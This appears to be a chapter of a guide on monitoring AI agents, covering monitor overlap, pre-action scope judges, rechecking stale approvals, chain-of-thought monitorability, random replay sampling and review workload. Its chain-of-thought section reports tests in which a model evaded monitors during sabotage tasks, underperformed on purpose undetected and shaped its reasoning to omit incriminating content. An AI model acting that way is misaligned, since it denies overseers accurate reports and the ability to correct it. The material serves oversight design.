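A new check helps only if it catches errors that the others miss. Suppose the shop adds a second monitor with the same error rates as the first, and replays a case if either raises an alarm. If the monitors miss errors independently, both will miss only 8 of the 200 errors. If they miss the same 40, the second monitor catches nothing new but still costs $50 a day to run. If its false alarms are independent of the first monitor's, it also triggers about 466 needless replays a day at $0.50 each, which brings the added cost to about $283 a day.

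Two monitors are more likely to miss the same errors if they use related models or read the same record. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8’s system card* raises this concern about Anthropic's safety assessment of that model. The evaluators came largely from the same family as the model under test, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The shop can measure the overlap by running both monitors on errors that people have confirmed and counting how many only the second one flags.

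### Checks before an action

A check that runs before an action can prevent a loss that replay would only discover afterwards. In *ScopeJudge*, Caldwell, Harley and colleagues (2026) tested such checks on agents that look for security flaws in computer systems and may attack only the systems the client has authorised. Before each tool call, a second model (the judge) checks whether the call stays within the client's request. The test set had 4,897 calls from tasks designed to lead agents beyond that request. Five professional testers labelled every call, and by majority vote 7.7% were violations.

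Caldwell and colleagues recommend one setting for operators who want to limit costs and another for those who can't tolerate a missed violation. The table gives the results per 1,000 calls, 77 of which are violations.

| | Cost-sensitive | Recall-first |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| What the judge reads, besides a general policy and the proposed call | The request and earlier calls | The request |
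| Violations caught | 67 (87%) | 73 (94%) |
| False alarms | 67 | 115 |
| Alarms that are real | 50% | 39% |
| Cost | $3.22 | $4.20 |

The recall-first setting adds eight or nine false alarms for each extra violation it catches, so it makes sense only if a missed violation is at least eight or nine times as bad as a false alarm. Errors are rarer at the shop, so a smaller share of the alarms would be real there in both settings. At a 2% error rate, with the same detection and false-alarm rates, only about 20% of the alarms would be real in the cost-sensitive setting and 13% in the recall-first one.

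The judge also has to know what the user asked for. When the judges read only the general policy and the proposed call, seven of the eight caught almost no violations. Adding the user's request raised the share caught to between 60% and 94%. These results come from single runs by researchers at a security firm, who didn't test whether an agent or an attacker could deceive the judge.

Some checks before an action need no model at all. Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Control for AI Agents*, describe one for approvals that have gone out of date. In their example, an insurance agent may approve claims below $5,000 without senior review, and it approves one for $4,800. Before the payment goes out, a revised estimate raises the loss to $7,200. The approval is still on file, but it no longer covers the claim. Their system handles this as follows:

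1. When the agent's action is approved, record every fact, rule version and authority behind the approval.
2. Log each later change to the case, and cancel the permission to pay if the change affects anything on that list.
3. Apply the rules again to the current facts, and send the case to a person if the rules require it.
4. Immediately before paying, confirm that the permission is still current.

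A re-run on saved data can't replace this check, because it leaves out everything that has changed since the original decision.

Bhadane and colleagues tested the rechecking system on 42 scripted cases. Given the final facts, 23 actions should not have gone ahead. A system that checked each action only once let 15 of them take effect, while the rechecking system let through one, where the facts changed after it had sent the action. Rechecking required more human work, raising the number of actions sent to a person from 5 to 14 out of 43.

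The comparison's design favours rechecking, because the researchers wrote the rules and the cases, and the other system could not recheck anything. They acknowledge that a simple check of the amount at payment would also have caught the larger claim. Their system can't detect a wrong fact in the log, a rule that nobody wrote down, or a payment made by another route.

### How reliable written reasoning is

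Many monitors read the agent's chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommended investing in this monitoring alongside other safety methods, but warned that it misses some misbehaviour and that developers' choices could make it less effective.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra described the model as harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. In tests that pushed it to evade monitors, Astra could underperform on purpose without detection, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks.

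Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* gives figures from OpenAI's system card on how often models changed the way they wrote their reasoning when OpenAI told them to. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, GPT-5.5 Thinking complied 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. Some successful simulated attacks contained no written reasoning, only tool calls.

OpenAI says these results come largely from tests in which it told Astra to evade monitoring, so they don't mean that Astra usually hides what it is doing. It also says Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions overall. Even so, OpenAI concluded that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

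Models' reasoning may keep getting harder to monitor. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied how well models reason without writing anything down and how well they control what they write. Better pretraining improved the first ability, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase the second. OpenAI calls these abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expects more capable models to be harder to monitor this way. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports a similar trend from the institute's tests of unreleased models.

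Training might also reverse some of the decline in monitorability. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its output. This improved monitorability in three test models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor.

Even when the reasoning is available, reading it can make a monitor worse. In an AISI test, GPT-6.2 Astra looked for violations in records of GPT-6 Astra's work. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), it missed 19% of the violations when it read only the actions and 51% when it also read the full reasoning. OpenAI hasn't published the number of records or explained the difference. AISI warns that models from the same family may have similar blind spots, and a plausible explanation for a bad action might persuade both.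 In other tests Exame mentions, reading the reasoning helped.

The shop should therefore test its monitor on confirmed errors, both with and without access to the agent's reasoning. Replay doesn't depend directly on that reasoning, because it compares the agent's actions across runs. But a replay is weaker evidence if the agent can distinguish it from the original situation, and Exame reports that models voiced suspicion of being evaluated far more often in one test than in real use.

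### Random replay of unflagged cases

The shop also has to replay a random sample of the 9,350 unflagged cases, because alarms alone don't show how many errors the monitor misses.

A 1% sample is about 94 cases a day. It contains an error every two or three days, and at a 60% correction rate, replay and review correct one about every four days. Replaying the cases and reviewing disagreements costs $48 a day, while the corrections save less than $10. The shop spends the remaining amount, roughly $38 a day, on information about its monitor.

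Over 30 days, the sample contains about 12 errors, and replay finds about 7 of them. To estimate how many errors the monitor misses each day, the shop divides 7 by the 1% sampling rate, the 60% correction rate and 30 days. The estimate is about 40, with a standard error of about 15, which falls to about 9 after 90 days. If 30 days of random replays find no errors, the shop can be 95% confident that the monitor misses fewer than about 17 a day.

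The estimate depends on the correction rate, which may be lower for unflagged errors because the agent may repeat mistakes that look normal to the monitor. If replay finds only 20% of these errors, the shop will see two or three in a month and conclude that the monitor misses 13 a day, when the true number is still 40. The shop should have people review a random sample, whether or not the re-runs agree. Reviewing all 94 cases a day would cost about $374, so the shop might do this for one month and then return to replay.

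The monitor's miss rate is the share of all errors that it misses, which is 40/200, or 20%, in the example. Replay finds only 96 of the 160 errors among the flagged cases, so reviewers also need to examine a random sample of the flagged cases that the re-runs cleared. Otherwise the shop would count only 136 errors in total (96 + 40) and put the miss rate at 40/136, or 29%.

### When selection probabilities differ

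With uniform sampling, most replays go to cases that are very unlikely to be wrong. In the shop's example, 30 of the 40 missed errors are among the 1,500 cases that score between 0.4 and 0.6, and the other 10 are among the 7,850 that score below 0.4. Sampling the higher-scoring group more heavily will find more errors, but to estimate the total, the shop has to weight each error it finds by 1/q, where q is the probability of selecting that case. An error found at a 2% selection rate counts as 50, because about 49 similar errors weren't selected.

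The table compares three ways to select about 94 cases a day. For simplicity, it assumes that people recognise every error in the sample.

| Selection rate, scores 0.4 to 0.6 | Selection rate, scores below 0.4 | Errors found in 30 days | Estimated misses a day, with standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 12 | 40 ± 12 |
| 2.7% | 0.68% | 26 | 40 ± 9 |
| 6% | 0.05% | 54 | 40 ± 26 |

Moderately heavier sampling of the higher-scoring group makes the estimate more precise. The most uneven plan finds the most errors but gives the worst estimate. In about 86% of months it finds no errors among the low-scoring cases, and the estimate is near 30. When it finds one, that error counts as 2,000 and raises the estimate to nearly 100. If the shop never selected low-scoring cases, it couldn't estimate their errors.

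Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, encountered the same problem in a method for training agents. Their agent answers questions by searching and reading documents. To find out how much one decision mattered, they restore the run to that point, try both the agent's choice and an alternative, and compare the final scores. They can't afford to do this for every decision, so a predictor estimates each decision's value and random replays correct the predictions:

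corrected value = d + (S/q) × (D − d).

Here d is the prediction, D is the difference measured by replay, and S is 1 if the researchers replayed the decision and 0 if they didn't. The corrected value is right on average even if the predictions are poor, as long as the researchers record the selection probabilities and fix the predictions before they see the replay results.

An individual correction can still be far too large. If d is 0.1, D is 1 and q is 5%, the corrected value is 0.1 + 20 × 0.9 = 18.1, although a decision can't really be worth more than 1. The variance of the corrected value is

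σ²/q + (1/q − 1) × (d − Δ)²,

where Δ is the decision's true average value and σ² is the variance of the replay results around it. Better predictions reduce only the second part. For the shop, this means that a better monitor can't make a tiny random sample reliable, because rare errors still turn up unpredictably.

Meng and colleagues measured the effect on 16,000 decisions with a minimum selection probability of 5%. The variance rose from 0.027 for the predictions to 1.90 after correction, and the top 1% of decisions carried about 26% of the total weight in the training signal. With the minimum at 20% and twice the replay budget, that share fell to 15%. With the replay budget unchanged, raising the minimum from 2% to 5% slightly increased the most extreme values, while raising it to 10% reduced them by about a third.

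### Labels that arrive late

The shop may not learn that a decision was wrong until a customer complains weeks later. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) studies this delay in fraud detection, where software approves low-risk transactions, blocks high-risk ones and sends the rest to analysts. In Deng's system, the software may approve a group of transactions automatically only while random audits provide enough evidence that few of them are fraudulent.

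An audit counts only once its label, the confirmed answer, has arrived. The system uses these labels to calculate an upper bound on the fraud rate, U. It allows automatic approval if

U + L × age ≤ limit,

where age is the average age of the labels and L is an assumed maximum for how fast the fraud rate could rise. On one day, the system had labels for 6,643 audits, of which 85 (1.3%) were fraudulent. The upper bound was 1.906% and the limit was 2%, so it allowed automatic approval with L set to zero. But the labels were about 15 days old on average. If L had been more than about 0.006 percentage points a day, the system would have refused. Deng proves that old labels can't guarantee the current error rate without some assumption of this kind.

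Deng counts audits and ordinary reviews against the same capacity, and an audit adds work only if the transaction would otherwise have been automatic. In data on online payments with labels three days late, analysts had to review 27.0% of transactions at a 5% audit rate, 23.2% at 10%, 29.5% at 20% and 37.6% at 30%. Too few audits left the software without the evidence to approve transactions by itself, and too many took up the time that automation had saved. Deng simulated the audits and delays on public data, so the best rate for a working business could be quite different.

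If complaints usually take three weeks to arrive, the shop shouldn't count yesterday's unflagged refusals as correct just because nobody has complained. If the same reviewers handle audits and urgent cases, the shop also needs to fix the audit rate in advance. Audits are the easiest work to drop on a busy day, and a sample without busy days may miss the days when the agent makes the most mistakes.

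### The limits of human review

The shop's replay policy requires about 12 hours of human review a day. Adding the 1% random sample takes another half hour if people review only the disagreements, but more than nine hours if they review every sampled case.

The review workload can also peak far above its average. In Deng's test on card payments, the system sent 35% of transactions to human reviewers in a typical hour, but all of them in the busiest 5% of hours. A shop that hires for the average would have to delay payments during those hours or let some through without review.

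Adding more reviews can also lower their quality. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, describe security analysts who face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and report that 71% of staff in security operations centres experience burnout. Caldwell and colleagues write that people who must approve every tool call soon begin to accept requests they don't understand. The shop can test for this decline in quality by mixing in a few cases whose right answer it already knows.

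Reviewers need subject knowledge too, and even experts disagree. The five testers in ScopeJudge were unanimous on 88% of calls. When Caldwell and colleagues scored each tester against the majority of the others, the average F1 score was 0.78. The best judge model reached 0.66. A single reviewer's verdict is a good but imperfect label, so difficult cases in a random audit deserve a second opinion.

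Srikumar and Nguyen recommend concentrating monitoring on high-stakes work. They also cite Anthropic's safety classifiers, which originally added 23% to computing costs. Anthropic reduced this to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and reserving more intensive analysis for the small share that the check flags. The shop divides work between its monitor and replays in a similar way, but a reviewer's time is much harder to scale than computing power.

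### Diagnosis after an incident

When an error gets past every check, the shop can restore the case and use counterfactual replay to find the step that caused it. It should also check whether the monitor flagged the case. If it didn't, the monitor may be missing similar cases, and the shop can search the unflagged ones for the same pattern. If the monitor did flag it, the failure was in the re-runs or the review.

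A good explanation of a failure doesn't guarantee a good safeguard. One model that Canale and Soulis tested was better at explaining failures than at preventing them. Before adding a rule based on a diagnosis, the shop should test the rule on saved cases and count the errors it would have stopped and the correct decisions it would have blocked.
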